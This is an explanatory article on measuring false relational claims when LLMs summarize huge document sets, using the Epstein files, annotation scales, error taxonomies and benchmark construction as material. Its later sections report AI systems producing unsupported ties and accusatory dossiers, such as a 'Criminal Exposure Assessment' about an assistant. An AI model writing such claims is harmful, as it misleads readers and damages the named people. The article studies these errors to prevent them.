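# Evaluating false relational claims when AI systems summarize millions of documents

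## How names in documents become claims about people

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read document collections too large for any person to finish. Newsrooms, researchers and hobbyists use them to find out who in such a collection is connected to whom. The models produce relational claims, which are statements that two entities stand in some relationship, such as "met", "employed" or "knew". An entity is a particular person, organisation, place or thing that documents refer to. Some of these claims are false and can hurt people. A model may call two people "associates" because their names appear on the same page, or attribute a real relationship to a stranger with the same name. Methods for catching such errors come partly from older work on databases and text analysis and partly from research on language models in 2025 and 2026.

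Many people have recently tried to read the US government's files on Jeffrey Epstein this way. Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, died in jail in 2019. The Justice Department released more than three million pages at the end of January 2026. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found that the pages were in no discernible order and full of duplicates.

### A list of twenty names

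In February 2026 two members of Congress, Ro Khanna and Thomas Massie, visited a Justice Department office to read versions of the Epstein files with fewer names blacked out. They searched for part of an afternoon and found six names. The next day Khanna read all six aloud in the House and accused the department of shielding "wealthy, powerful" people, according to CBS News' *Rep. Khanna names 6 men he says were redacted from Epstein files*. One of the six appears in the files nearly 200 times and another more than 4,700 times. The other four appear only in a list of 20 names that came with 20 blacked-out photographs. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche then wrote that several of the six were "completely random people" who had been in an FBI lineup years earlier and had nothing to do with Epstein. By his account, they were fillers, people whose pictures investigators show to a witness alongside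 a suspect's.

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reported that the public version of the list at first showed only two names, Epstein's and that of his convicted accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell, which helps explain why the black bars over the rest looked like protection. Khanna alleged no specific offence and said that appearing in the files did not amount to wrongdoing. The mistake was to infer from a man's presence on a list with Epstein that he was powerful and had something to hide. No summarizing system was involved. Khanna also told the House that if two hours had produced six hidden men, people should imagine how many more were in three million files. By the department's account, only two of the six should have been counted, so the projection was three times too high.

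A mention is a stretch of text that refers to an entity, such as a name, a title or a pronoun. A co-mention is the appearance of two entities in the same passage or document, which by itself establishes no relationship. An unrelated pair is two entities that appear on the same page although the documents support no relationship between them. Claim strength is how much a claim asserts, from co-mention through contact and acquaintance to joint action. A false relational claim is one that the documents do not support, either at the strength it states or for the people it links.

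The Epstein files contain many pairs of people who have no relationship to each other. In *I Am in the Epstein Files* (2026), Schneier, a well-known security expert, reports that his name appears once, in a dismissive aside in someone else's email. A rabbi with the same surname, who is unrelated as far as either knows, also appears once. Reason's *How Thousands of Randos Like Me Landed in the Epstein Files* (2026) traces its reporter's inclusion to an FBI press compilation that contained both an article about surveillance of a science fiction author and a piece on Epstein. It also describes a comedian whose name appeared in a newsletter in Epstein's inbox, and whom a betting site's official account promptly called "the #1 suspect".

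Two larger counts show that these cases are not unusual. *Epstein Files · Network*, epstein-data's site charting the people in the files, checked 2,002 documents that name one former US president. About 71% held a single passing mention, often in a press clipping, and one concerned the 1992 election. *Him Too?* (Gertsberg, Pagel and Volkova, 2026) searched 1.29 million documents for 92,698 chief executives and directors of US public companies and found the names of 13,450, or 14.5%. It then used an LLM to separate messages and meetings with Epstein from incidental mentions, and dropped people with the 100 most common surnames because those matches were the most likely to be namesakes. Of the 82,540 people left, 2,338, or 2.8%, had any recorded contact, and 841 had contact in five or more documents. The two percentages have different denominators, but the gap suggests that most of the names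 a search finds belong to people with no recorded contact with Epstein.

The pattern reverses for emails, since seven in ten of the dated emails that named a director recorded contact. Much of the traffic comes from a minority of people who have real ties. The risk of a false reading therefore falls mostly on the many people who appear only once or twice, and a system can read most emails correctly and still be wrong about most people.

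### The same reading, automated

The Epstein Document Network Explorer is a website that automates this kind of reading. It covers emails that a House committee released before the Justice Department's large release. Its welcome notice, reproduced in beSpacific's *Welcome to the Epstein Document Network Explorer*, says that LLMs extracted the relationships from the raw text and that "some errors and omissions" are likely. Each relationship links to its document, with the names highlighted, so visitors can check it.

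DrJesnil's *Epstein Document Network Explorer* copies the project's technical description from the original by Max Andrews. According to that description, a text-recognition program converts page images to text. Claude, Anthropic's LLM, then breaks each document into records of an actor, an action and a target, with a date and place where it finds them. In a second pass, software looks for similar names and Claude decides which belong to the same person. The result is a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose edges are relational claims. By default, the site displays people within three steps of Epstein, and when it has to leave some out, it prioritises those with the most connections.

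The link to the document is a useful safeguard that many tools lack. But it protects only against errors that are visible on the linked page, and only for visitors who click, since the others see just a line between two names.

### One sentence through the whole system

Suppose an assistant's memo contains this sentence: "Ms. Hale had seated R. Voss beside Daniel Orr at the Geneva dinner, but he cancelled." R. Voss is Rita Voss, an interpreter, so "he" refers to Orr. The sentence supports a claim about a seating plan, but not a claim that Voss and Orr ever met.

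Errors can start with scanning and text recognition. The House committee's files came mostly as loose page images, and 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files* describes a volunteer who had an LLM transcribe them and piece the documents back together. Some transcripts were gibberish. An error that leaves readable text is worse, because nothing looks damaged. If the memo continues onto a second page after the word "dinner" and that page is lost, the first page still ends with a complete sentence in which Hale seated Voss beside Orr.

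Next, software finds the mentions. It should mark Hale, Voss and Orr as people, but Geneva is also a woman's first name, so an inaccurate tagger may count it as a fourth guest. Such errors are common. The raw extraction behind epstein-data's graph had 17,997 nodes, and the site's makers removed 5,016 of them as junk, including the words "Sent" and "Subject" from email headers.

The next step is entity resolution, which means deciding which mentions or records refer to the same entity. A related task, entity linking, matches a mention to an entry in a reference list such as Wikidata, a public database of people and things, or determines that no entry matches. If the collection often mentions a banker named Richard Voss, the system may take "R. Voss" for him and attribute the interpreter's seat to the banker. This error, treating two different entities as one, is called a false merge. Ordinary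 instructions can encourage it. The extraction prompt in *MDER-DR* (2026), a paper on question answering, tells the model to replace short names and pronouns with the "most complete identifier" for the entity. This works when "Joe" clearly refers to the John Doe in the previous line, but the most complete identifier available for "R. Voss" may belong to the wrong man.

Tools that match on names alone can do little to avoid confusing namesakes. 404 Media's *This Tool Searches the Epstein Files For Your LinkedIn Contacts* covers one that compares a user's professional contacts with the files. The tool gave 404 Media's reporter 22 matches, many of them probably false, with five hits for an "Adam S." Data that could distinguish namesakes is often unavailable. Gertsberg and colleagues, for example, could not use email addresses because the department had blacked out most of them. The opposite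 error, a false split, treats one entity as two or more and can separate a claim from its correction. If a system treats "Ms. Hale" and "Joan Hale" as two people, Joan Hale's later note that Orr never came is no longer grouped with the seating plan.

Relation extraction turns the text into records of the form "entity, relationship, entity", and the wording of the request matters a good deal. Microsoft's *Indexing Methods* documents GraphRAG, software that builds a knowledge graph so that an LLM can answer questions about a collection. Its standard method asks the model to describe the relationship between each pair of entities in a stretch of text, which presupposes that there is one. Its cheaper method doesn't ask the model and instead records a relationship between any two entities that appear in the same stretch of text. A passage with *n* names contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the memo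 yields three edges in the graph, and a list of 20 names yields 190 if it fits into one stretch of text. Microsoft warns that the cheaper method produces a noisier graph and recommends the standard method to users who want to explore the graph itself.

Other prompts both discourage and encourage unsupported claims. The prompt in *Librarian Agents* (2026) tells the model not to infer anything beyond the text, then to rate each relationship's strength from 1 to 10. The model may return no records, but the scale has no zero for a pair that merely shares a sentence. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (2026) uses a prompt that calls for "general and timeless" relationship types, such as "PROFESSOR" instead of "BECAME_PROFESSOR". Applied to the memo, that instruction would turn "had seated beside", a plan for one evening, into something like "DINNER_COMPANION".

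Merging the records into a knowledge graph strips away more context. The Explorer removes duplicate edges before it draws the network, so a pair with one hostile email and a pair with ten years of friendly ones can each end up as one line. If a graph weights its edges by number of documents, copies inflate the count. Fowler and Diaz found one Justice Department presentation six times in the release, each time with different parts blacked out, and a system could count it as six pieces of evidence. Edges also connect people indirectly. If someone else's dinner invitation links the banker Voss to Orr, and Orr has an edge to a convicted fraudster, the graph places Voss two steps from the fraudster.

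When a user asks who Orr's associates were, retrieval selects the passages from the collection that a model will read before it answers. The page with the seating plan ranks high because it contains Orr's full name. The stray page that begins "but he cancelled" contains no name, so a search for Orr will probably miss it. Selecting messages by content also introduces bias. FlowingData's *Jeffrey Epstein's network via 1.4m emails* (2026) presents an analysis in which an LLM gave messages an "alarm index" to find the more troublesome threads. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but anyone who reads only the high-scoring messages will miss the dull ones that might explain them.

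Last, the model writes its summary: "Richard Voss, a banker and associate of Daniel Orr, dined with him in Geneva." A summary template can lead the model to add unsupported claims. Fast Company describes Jwiki, a set of dossiers on Epstein's contacts whose entries are labeled as AI-generated. The entry on one of his assistants ends with a "Criminal Exposure Assessment" citing laws the person may have broken. A template with that heading can lead the model to write an assessment even when the record contains only a name. Chatbots can make similar errors without a template. Firstpost's *How AI Turned the Epstein Files Into a Viral Misinformation Trap* discusses an answer about Indian names in the files that blurred the difference between being mentioned and being accused.

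The sentence about Richard Voss names the wrong person and makes too strong a claim, so correcting only one of these errors would leave it false. Most of the steps that produced it were defensible given their inputs, so testers need to measure each stage separately and also work out how errors accumulate across stages.

### Counting what a system gets right

To score a system, testers need reference annotations: the answers, prepared by people or known by construction, against which they compare its output. Suppose people read a batch of memos and agree that the text supports 10 relational claims. A system reports 8 claims, of which 6 are among the 10. Precision is the share of a system's claims that are correct, here 6/8 or 75%. Recall is the share of the correct claims available that a system reports, here 6/10 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

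F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Researchers like F1 because a system needs both good precision and good recall to score well. But it can be misleading for claims about people. A second system that reports 14 claims from the same memos and gets 8 right has a precision of 57% and a recall of 80%, and its F1 is also 0.67. It finds two more true ties than the first system but makes six false claims instead of two. Someone who wants leads to follow up might prefer the second system, but the people named in the four extra false claims would not.

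### Support and truth

"Correct" in that count means that the documents support the claim, which is different from the claim being true. Documents can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. Reason recounts a call to the FBI in which a man claimed to have witnessed ritual killings of babies involving one former and one future US president. Agents concluded that the caller's timeline made no sense. The files support the claim that a man told the FBI this. If a system drops "a man told the FBI that", the resulting claim is false and the files don't support it, even though every name in it appears in them. Richard Voss and Daniel Orr, on the other hand, may be old friends. The claim that they are associates would then be true, but the memo still wouldn't support it.

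Most tests measure whether the documents support a claim rather than whether it is true, because annotators have the documents in front of them but can't check the facts as directly. The Explorer's notice likewise invites visitors to check whether a relationship is accurate "according to the document". A system could get a perfect score on such a test while repeating every lie in the collection. DW's *Fact check* (2026) quotes Steve Eder, a *New York Times* reporter, as saying of the Epstein release that the files' status as public records "does not mean they are verified, true or accurate".

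The lineup case shows why the first test should still be whether the document supports the claim. Blanche's explanation concerns facts outside the document, and he gave it while his department was under attack. CBS News noted that the list's purpose was not entirely clear from the document. An evaluator can find the error without trusting the department, because a list of names with no stated purpose does not support a tie between Epstein and anyone on it, whoever those men are.

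Establishing whether a claim is true takes other evidence, and usually people to weigh it before publication. DW reports that Dylan Freedman at the *New York Times* used AI to write a tool that pulled every page of search results for key figures into a spreadsheet. Reporters then went through the mentions in context and checked the information themselves.

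## Defining the relationship and the evidence it needs

Two annotators can disagree about whether a memo shows that Daniel Orr "knew" another guest, because one accepts a single dinner as evidence and the other wants signs of a longer tie. Any precision figure based on their answers would depend partly on who did the checking. To avoid this, a team should write down, before labelling starts, what each kind of claim asserts and the minimum evidence needed to support it.

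### A scale of claim strength

The scale below orders relational claims roughly by how much they assert. It is a working tool, not an established standard. A team can merge levels or move a boundary, provided it does so before seeing any system's output.

| Level | Claim | Least evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named in the same collection | Each name occurs somewhere and refers to the right person | A namesake's appearance |
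| 2 | Named in the same document | Both names in one email, letter or article | Two articles in one press compilation |
| 3 | Named in the same passage | Both names in one paragraph or list | Names many pages apart in a long report |
| 4 | One mentioned the other | Words that one of them wrote or spoke refer to the other | A third person's remark about both |
| 5 | Contact | A message or call from one to the other | An unsent draft |
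| 6 | Meeting | A statement that the two met, or were together and dealt with each other | A calendar entry; attendance at the same large event |
| 7 | Acquaintance | A statement that they knew each other, or an exchange that makes no sense otherwise | One meeting |
| 8 | Continuing association | A stated tie that outlasts one occasion, such as client or friend, or dealings on several separate dates | Many copies of one email |
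| 9 | Joint action | A statement that both took part in a particular act | Membership of the same organisation |

Levels 1 to 3 describe only where names appear. Level 4 is one-sided. Schneier reaches it only with the person whose email mentions him.

A higher level does not include all the lower ones. Strangers can sign the same petition, so evidence that two people signed it supports joint action but not "they met". Similarly, an employee of a large company may never have met its owner. Annotators should therefore check each claim against its own row.

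Several of these thresholds follow the Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2008), written for people who label relationships in text. Under its "Reasonable Reader Rule", annotators record a relationship only if it holds on every reasonable reading of the sentence. "Ms. Hale had seated R. Voss beside Daniel Orr" doesn't establish that Voss and Orr met, because a guest who is assigned a seat may not attend. Annotators also may not infer a professional relationship from "President Clinton met with Yasser Arafat last week" or a lasting personal one from "He visited her in the hospital". A lasting relationship requires personal contact, or a reasonable assumption of it, and some sign that the relationship exists outside the interaction described.

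The same rulebook is more lenient with "classmate" and "neighbor", on the grounds that these words usually imply personal contact. If a claim is about a named person, it is better to keep "classmate" than to change it to "knew", because two pupils in a year group of 400 may never have spoken.

Two of the ACE rules don't suit large collections. Annotators may use evidence only from the sentence that names both people, so "Frank and James worked for Comcast" gets no family label even if another page identifies them as brothers. A summary draws on many pages, so annotators checking one should be able to use any passage, provided they list all those they rely on. ACE annotators also skip negated relationships, but evaluators need a record of these to find summaries that omit denials. Besides the level, each label should therefore include the direction, the date, the status (fact, allegation,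 plan or denial) and the supporting passages.

Evaluators also need a rule for claims that the documents support only when combined with outside knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give the example of an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus's green jackets and a summary that credits him with winning the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that Masters winners receive a green jacket can see that the article supports the summary. They label such sentences "Out-Dependent" and require the annotator to cite a reliable web page. On average across the models they tested, about 9% of summary sentences fell into this class. In files about people, outside knowledge often supplies an identity, as when a letter thanks "the mayor" and the annotator looks up who held the office that year. With a separate label, a team can report such claims apart from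 those that the documents support on their own.

### Seven ways a claim can be false

The invented examples below add one person, Lena Marsh, to the Geneva dinner.

| Error | In the document | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship stated | A list of 200 guests includes Orr and Marsh. | "Orr knew Marsh." |
| Strength raised | Orr writes: "I met Marsh once, at a trade fair." | "Marsh was a longtime associate of Orr." |
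| Direction reversed | "Marsh reported Orr to the tax office." | "Orr reported Marsh to the tax office." |
| Wrong time | "Marsh left Orr's firm for good in 2009." | "Marsh worked for Orr in 2015." |
| Denial dropped | "Marsh denies that she ever visited Orr's house." | "Marsh visited Orr's house." |
| Allegation or plan reported as fact | "A former tenant alleges that Orr and Marsh forged the lease." | "Orr and Marsh forged the lease." |
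| Wrong person | "R. Voss interpreted for Orr." (R. Voss is Rita.) | "Richard Voss interpreted for Orr." |

"No relationship stated" applies when the evidence stops at level 3. "Strength raised" applies when the documents record some dealings between the two people and the claim goes beyond them. A summary can also omit a denial without reversing it. If a document contains both an accusation against Marsh and Marsh's reply, "police allege that Marsh visited the house" is accurate but leaves out the reply. Teams have to decide whether to count that omission as an error, and counting it is safer for Marsh.

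One claim can contain several errors. "Richard Voss dined with Orr in Geneva" names the wrong person and also presents a plan as fact. Annotators should first decide whether the name is right, then judge the rest of the claim as if it were. Otherwise, a wrong name will hide the other errors.

Evaluators should also judge one claim at a time. Most benchmarks for faithful summaries give each summary a single human verdict. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five LLMs judge summaries from four such benchmarks sentence by sentence. On one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. On the other three, the share was between 2% and 14%. A human reviewer then checked 78 flagged sentences from these summaries against the source documents and found 61 of them unfaithful. People apparently tend to pass a summary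 when most of it is right. The errors they missed included distorted relationships, overstatement and wrong attribution.

A sentence can hide an error in the same way. Annotators should therefore receive "Richard Voss, a banker and associate of Daniel Orr, dined with him in Geneva" as two relational claims, one about the association and one about the dinner.

### What existing error lists miss

Researchers already have lists of the ways in which generated text goes wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, sorted errors in news summaries into seven types:

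- a wrong predicate, meaning the verb or relation
- a wrong entity
- a wrong circumstance, such as place or time
- a pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing
- a faulty link between statements
- information that the article does not contain
- grammar too broken to interpret

*Where did you get that?* (2025) adapts FRANK to check statements in a summary against the passages cited for them.

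Some of these types are too broad for claims about people. FRANK's entity error covers both naming the wrong person and swapping who did what to whom, so "Richard Voss interpreted for Orr" and "Orr reported Marsh to the tax office" would get the same code. Its circumstance error covers both time and modality (whether something happened, might happen or was only supposed to happen), so a misdated job and a plan reported as fact would also share a code.

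*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024), the FAVA paper, sorts errors into six types: entity, relation, contradictory sentence, invented, subjective and unverifiable. Its annotators checked chatbot answers against evidence from the web, not a given set of documents, so a friendship that the web confirms would count as correct even if the collection doesn't mention it. Relation errors made up only 4.7% of the errors in ChatGPT's answers and 2.8% of those in Llama2-Chat-70B's. These figures don't show that false ties were rare, because a private tie with no web evidence either way would count as "unverifiable".

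The two lists also use the same terms for different errors. FAVA's example of a relation error is "Messi acquired PSG", when the football club PSG had acquired Messi. Under FRANK, that reversal is an entity error. Comparing "relation error" rates across studies therefore requires checking how each study defines the term. *PFME* (2024) also criticised FAVA's error types, especially "invented", "subjective" and "unverifiable", as subjective and lacking standard criteria.

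Neither list has a category for overstating how strong a tie is. "Longtime associate" would often be counted as an "extrinsic" error, meaning a statement that goes beyond the source. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), extrinsic errors made up 95% of all faithfulness errors in summaries of books, a count that does not distinguish an invented friendship from an invented date. Relation errors were 54% of the remaining 5%, or under 3% of the total. *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation error that covers fabricated, misattributed and exaggerated ties, but its automatic score filters out reporting verbs, so a word like "alleged" can be removed before scoring.

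*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) describes the existing error type closest to inferring a relationship from co-mention. It is called "circumstantial inference", a plausible conclusion without direct evidence. In one chat, Greg and Betsy argue over who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and the summary identifies Peyton as the daughter, although "Honey" could also refer to a partner. Such inferences accounted for about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, against 1% for BART, a smaller and older model. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B are now old too, so the 38% is a poor guide to current systems, but the category is still useful. Ferracane and colleagues consider some of these inferences reasonable in everyday conversation but more serious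 elsewhere, as when a summary infers diabetes from talk about blood sugar. A guess about who is tied to a convicted criminal is also one of the more serious cases.

### "Associated with" and "linked to"

Some wording can pass any literal check. If two names share a page, a publisher can defend "Marsh has been linked to Orr" by producing the page, although many readers will take it to mean that the two had dealings. The same difficulty arises in defamation law, where *The Problem of Indirect Defamation* (Cohn, 1993) deals with omitted facts, implication and innuendo.

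Health reporting offers a precedent for scoring such words. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, placed claims on a seven-point scale that runs from no statement to an unconditional claim of cause. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" counted as correlational, and "Drinking wine linked to cancer risk" counted as ambiguous, one step higher. They compared each university press release with the journal article behind it and found that 33% of the main claims from correlational research were stronger in the press release. Coders can score relational claims the same way, by comparing the level of each claim with the level of its source. Relational claims are harder to score, though, because the step from "might increase" to "increases" is visible in the wording,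 while coders often have to judge acquaintance from the content of several letters.

Literal scoring is one of two ways to assign a level to a vague claim. It uses the weakest fact that would make the sentence true, which for "linked to" may be no more than a shared page. A team can test this method by checking whether several annotators, working independently from the same claims and passages, choose the same levels. Literal scoring takes little effort and is repeatable, but a system could achieve perfect precision under it by writing "linked to" about every pair of names in the collection.

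The alternative is to score what a typical reader infers. *Causal implicatures from correlational statements* (Gershman and Ullman, 2023) provides a method that can be adapted. Participants read sentences such as "Themaglin is associated with Pneuben" and chose which thing caused the other. The nonsense words prevented them from drawing on prior knowledge. A later version added the option that a third factor explained both. Even then, 47% of responses to the plain "associated with" sentence were causal.

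That result concerns causes, so it doesn't show how readers understand "associated with" when it links two people. The added option also required a hidden common factor, so participants who saw no connection at all had no answer to choose. A version for relational claims could show readers one sentence with invented names, without the documents, and ask what they now believe about the pair. Readers would choose from the nine levels, described in plain words, or "can't tell".

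Suppose the documents only mention Marsh and Orr in the same passage, but 62 of 100 readers take "Marsh has been linked to Orr" to mean contact or something stronger. Literal scoring would pass the claim, but reader scoring would fail it under a rule that rejects any claim from which more than half of readers infer an unsupported tie. The evaluator chooses both the cutoff and the panel of readers. Ding and colleagues criticise an established annotation framework for relying on an idealised "generic hearer" when real annotators differ in background and expertise. Publishing the full spread of answers is therefore better than publishing only the majority view.

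Literal scoring is enough for comparing extraction systems whose output goes only to other software. Text for the public also needs reader scoring, because readers' beliefs can hurt Marsh. Often the simplest solution is to ban the vague words and have the system write "appears on the same guest list as".

### Co-mention as a label of its own

Rules for annotators don't help much if the system has no label for a pair of names without a relationship. One solution is to include co-mention in the list of relationship labels. Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adapting LLM-SC to Living Sacred Heritage*, a study of 2,500 Tripadvisor reviews of the Pashupatinath Temple in Kathmandu. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, extracted concepts such as rituals and sacred places and labeled the connections between them as co-occurrence, causal, description or contrast. Of the 5,590 relation records,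 1,962, or 35%, carried the co-occurrence label. Without it, the model would have had to drop those pairs or give them a stronger label. An explicit label also separates pairs that the system checked and found unrelated from pairs it never checked, which matters when reference annotations are incomplete.

The study also shows how such a label can fail. The prompt listed the four labels without defining them. Annotators checked the first relation that the model had listed for each review. They accepted 63 of 87 co-occurrence records (72%), a lower rate than for causal, description or contrast. This is odd because any two things that a review mentions do occur together in it. Either some of the concepts were not properly grounded in the text, or the annotators expected co-occurrence to mean more than appearing in the same review. A one-line definition would have removed the second possibility.

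Later processing must also preserve the label. To measure the overall shape of their network, Pant and colleagues reduced each connected pair to a single line, whatever its label. That is reasonable for counting connections between concepts, but in a graph of people it would make two names on the same guest list look like a friendship. It is safer to store co-mentions separately and keep them out of any graph that the public will read as showing relationships.

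### Two annotators and one passage

This invented passage names five people, which makes ten pairs: "Hale phoned Orr on Monday. She then emailed him the invitation and copied in Marsh. Marsh and Lund both spoke at the afternoon session. Orr's lawyer, Dana Pike, was due to meet Lund on Friday." Two annotators decide, for each pair, whether the passage supports contact or anything stronger (levels 5 to 9).

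Both annotators say yes to Hale and Orr, Hale and Marsh, and Orr and Pike. They say no to five other pairs, including Lund and Pike, who have only planned to meet. Only Annotator A says yes to Orr and Marsh, who received the same email, and to Marsh and Lund, who spoke at the same session.

| | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A: no | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

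They agree on 8 of 10 pairs, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.8, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A says yes 50% of the time and B says yes 30% of the time, so by chance both would say yes in 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of cases and both would say no in 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. That makes *p*ₑ 0.5 and κ = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

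The correction can be large. The annotators in the temple study agreed on whether a relation existed in 80.4% of 194 cases, almost the same rate as A and B, but their kappa was only 0.38. Solving the formula for *p*ₑ gives about 0.68. The annotators accepted most of the candidates, so they would often have agreed by chance.

A and B's two disagreements have the same cause. A thinks that people who received the same email or attended the same event have been in contact, while B requires something to pass between them. The level 5 rule, "a message or call from one to the other", did not prevent this, because A read the shared email as a message between everyone on it. The team can add a sentence: "People who receive the same message or attend the same event have had no contact with each other unless the documents record an exchange between them." The answer for Hale and Marsh stays yes, because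 Hale sent Marsh the email. The team should then test the new wording on fresh passages, since agreement on the passage that prompted it would prove little. The test also needs far more than ten pairs, because changing a single answer among these ten would move kappa by about 0.2.

In earlier studies, people agreed more on whether a statement was wrong than on what was wrong with it. Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa for several annotators. They report 0.58 on whether a sentence was factual and 0.39 on the type of error, even though the second figure covers only sentences that all three annotators had judged false. Mishra and colleagues report 75.1% agreement on detecting errors and 60.3% on their exact type. Headline error rates should therefore be based on whether a statement is supported, and the seven error types should be used to diagnose what went wrong.

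High agreement does not make a rule right. If B had shared A's view of group emails and events, kappa would have been 1, and Marsh would have been falsely linked to both Orr and Lund.

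## Building a test collection with known relationships

To measure how often a system invents relationships, a team needs a collection in which it already knows which people are related and which only appear on the same page. The team can annotate real documents, generate documents from a set of invented facts, or add generated documents to a real collection.

| | Annotated real documents | Generated documents | Generated documents planted in real ones |
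|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High | Low, unless the team adds scanning errors, duplicates and contradictions | High for the surroundings, lower for the planted pages |
| Cost | High, and it grows with the number of pairs | Mostly the work of writing templates | Templates, plus running the system on the real collection |
| Leakage into training data | Likely if the documents are public | Unlikely if the team generates new ones for each test | Unlikely for the planted people |
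| Certainty of the answers | Limited by what annotators notice | High, if the text matches the facts | High for the planted people only |

Leakage matters because a model that saw the documents in training can answer from memory. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė et al., 2025) gives the example of Mozart's date of birth. If a model answers correctly, we can't tell whether it found the date in the documents or already knew it. Altering public documents is hard because related documents must be edited to match. Moving Mozart's birth to 2025 would also mean editing the article on Beethoven, who might have met him in 1787.

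Memory can also produce errors in relational claims. A model may report that two politicians are friends because its training data included news about them, even though nothing in the collection supports the claim. An annotator who remembers the same news may let the claim pass. For this reason, Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) avoided public text in *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents* and had an LLM write documents about entities and events that don't exist.

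### How missing labels make correct claims look false

DocRED, a widely used 2019 test of relation extraction, consists of Wikipedia passages. An average passage has about 200 words and 20 entities, which makes nearly 400 pairs when direction counts. With 97 possible labels for each pair, including "no relation", annotators would have had to consider some 38,000 possible records per passage. Software therefore proposed candidates, about 20 per passage from Wikidata and 8 from a relation extraction model. Annotators deleted the wrong ones and kept about 12. DocRED treats any relationship that neither source proposed as absent.

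Wikidata has many gaps, which carried over into DocRED's labels. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites a passage about the Taylor Swift song "I Knew You Were Trouble", which Max Martin and Shellback produced. The labels listed only Martin as a producer, so a system that also named Shellback lost points for a correct answer.

To repair the labels, Tan and colleagues trained three newer models on parts of the data and used them to propose relationships in the other passages. Two people checked each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. The team also added relationships that follow by logic. For example, if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling. In the corrected version, Re-DocRED, the evaluation passages average 34.7 relationships, up from 12.3. By that count, about 65% of the relationships had been missing.

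Correcting the answer key changed the scores substantially. A model called KD-DocRE, trained on the original labels, had a precision of 65% and a recall of 64% when scored against those same labels. A model with the same design and training labels had a precision of 92% and a recall of 32% when scored against the corrected key. The two tests may not cover exactly the same passages, but the scores clearly indicate that most of the claims that had looked false were correct, and that the model had missed many more relationships than the original key showed. When Tan and colleagues corrected both the training labels and the answer key, F1 rose by about 13 points.

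The corrected key probably overstates the performance of KD-DocRE, one of the three models that proposed candidates for it. The key still lacks any relationship that none of these models proposed and no logical rule supplied. But JEREX, which had no part in the relabelling, also gained 13.6 points of F1 from the full correction. A second round of proposals still added six relationships per passage, so others may still be missing.

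TACRED, a set of 106,264 sentences labelled by crowd workers, contained both false relations and missed ones. *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) used trained annotators to recheck the roughly 5,000 sentences where 49 models most often disagreed with the labels. The annotators changed about half of these labels, against 8% to 9% in a comparison group of easier sentences. On the corrected labels, the models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1 without retraining.

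About 49% of the changes removed a false relationship from the answer key. For example, one sentence reported that Alan Gross was arrested at the Havana airport, and crowd workers had labeled Havana as his place of residence. A system that made the same mistake would have been marked correct. Another 36% of the changes added a relationship where the key had none.

In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) relabelled the whole set and changed 23.9% of the labels. This time three quarters of the changes went from "no relation" to a relationship. Part of the difference arises because they broadened some definitions, for instance by counting any branch or office as an organisation's headquarters. On relationships whose definitions had stayed the same, SpanBERT, a language model trained on the old labels, had a precision of 74.7% against the old key and 84.9% against the new one. The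 share of its claims that counted as false therefore fell from about 25% to 15% with no change to the model. Some of this fall may be due to ambiguous sentences that Stoica and colleagues dropped.

These models are long out of date and their scores have only historical interest, but the problem with the labels remains. A team that annotates real files should use three separate labels: related, checked and found unrelated, and not checked. When a system reports a relationship that isn't in the answer key, someone should read the documents before counting it as false. Annotators should also read a random sample of pairs that no system proposed, because a key built only from systems' proposals will omit any relationship that all of them missed.

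### Starting from a database of facts

The alternative is to decide the facts first and write the documents afterwards. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, calls his version of this method RIKER. It works as follows:

1. Software fills pools with invented names, companies, addresses and other details.
2. It draws from the pools to build a database of facts, such as who rents which property from whom. The database also records which optional clauses each lease lacks.
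3. Templates turn the facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations. The software varies the tone, the order of sections and the standard wording. Because every template draws on the same pools, the agent who closed a lease can reappear in a field report and a staff evaluation.
4. The software generates questions at twelve levels of difficulty and works out the answers from the database. Four levels concern a single document, six require counting or comparing across documents, and two concern things that aren't there.
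5. Fixed rules compare the system's replies with the answers, without a human or an LLM as judge.

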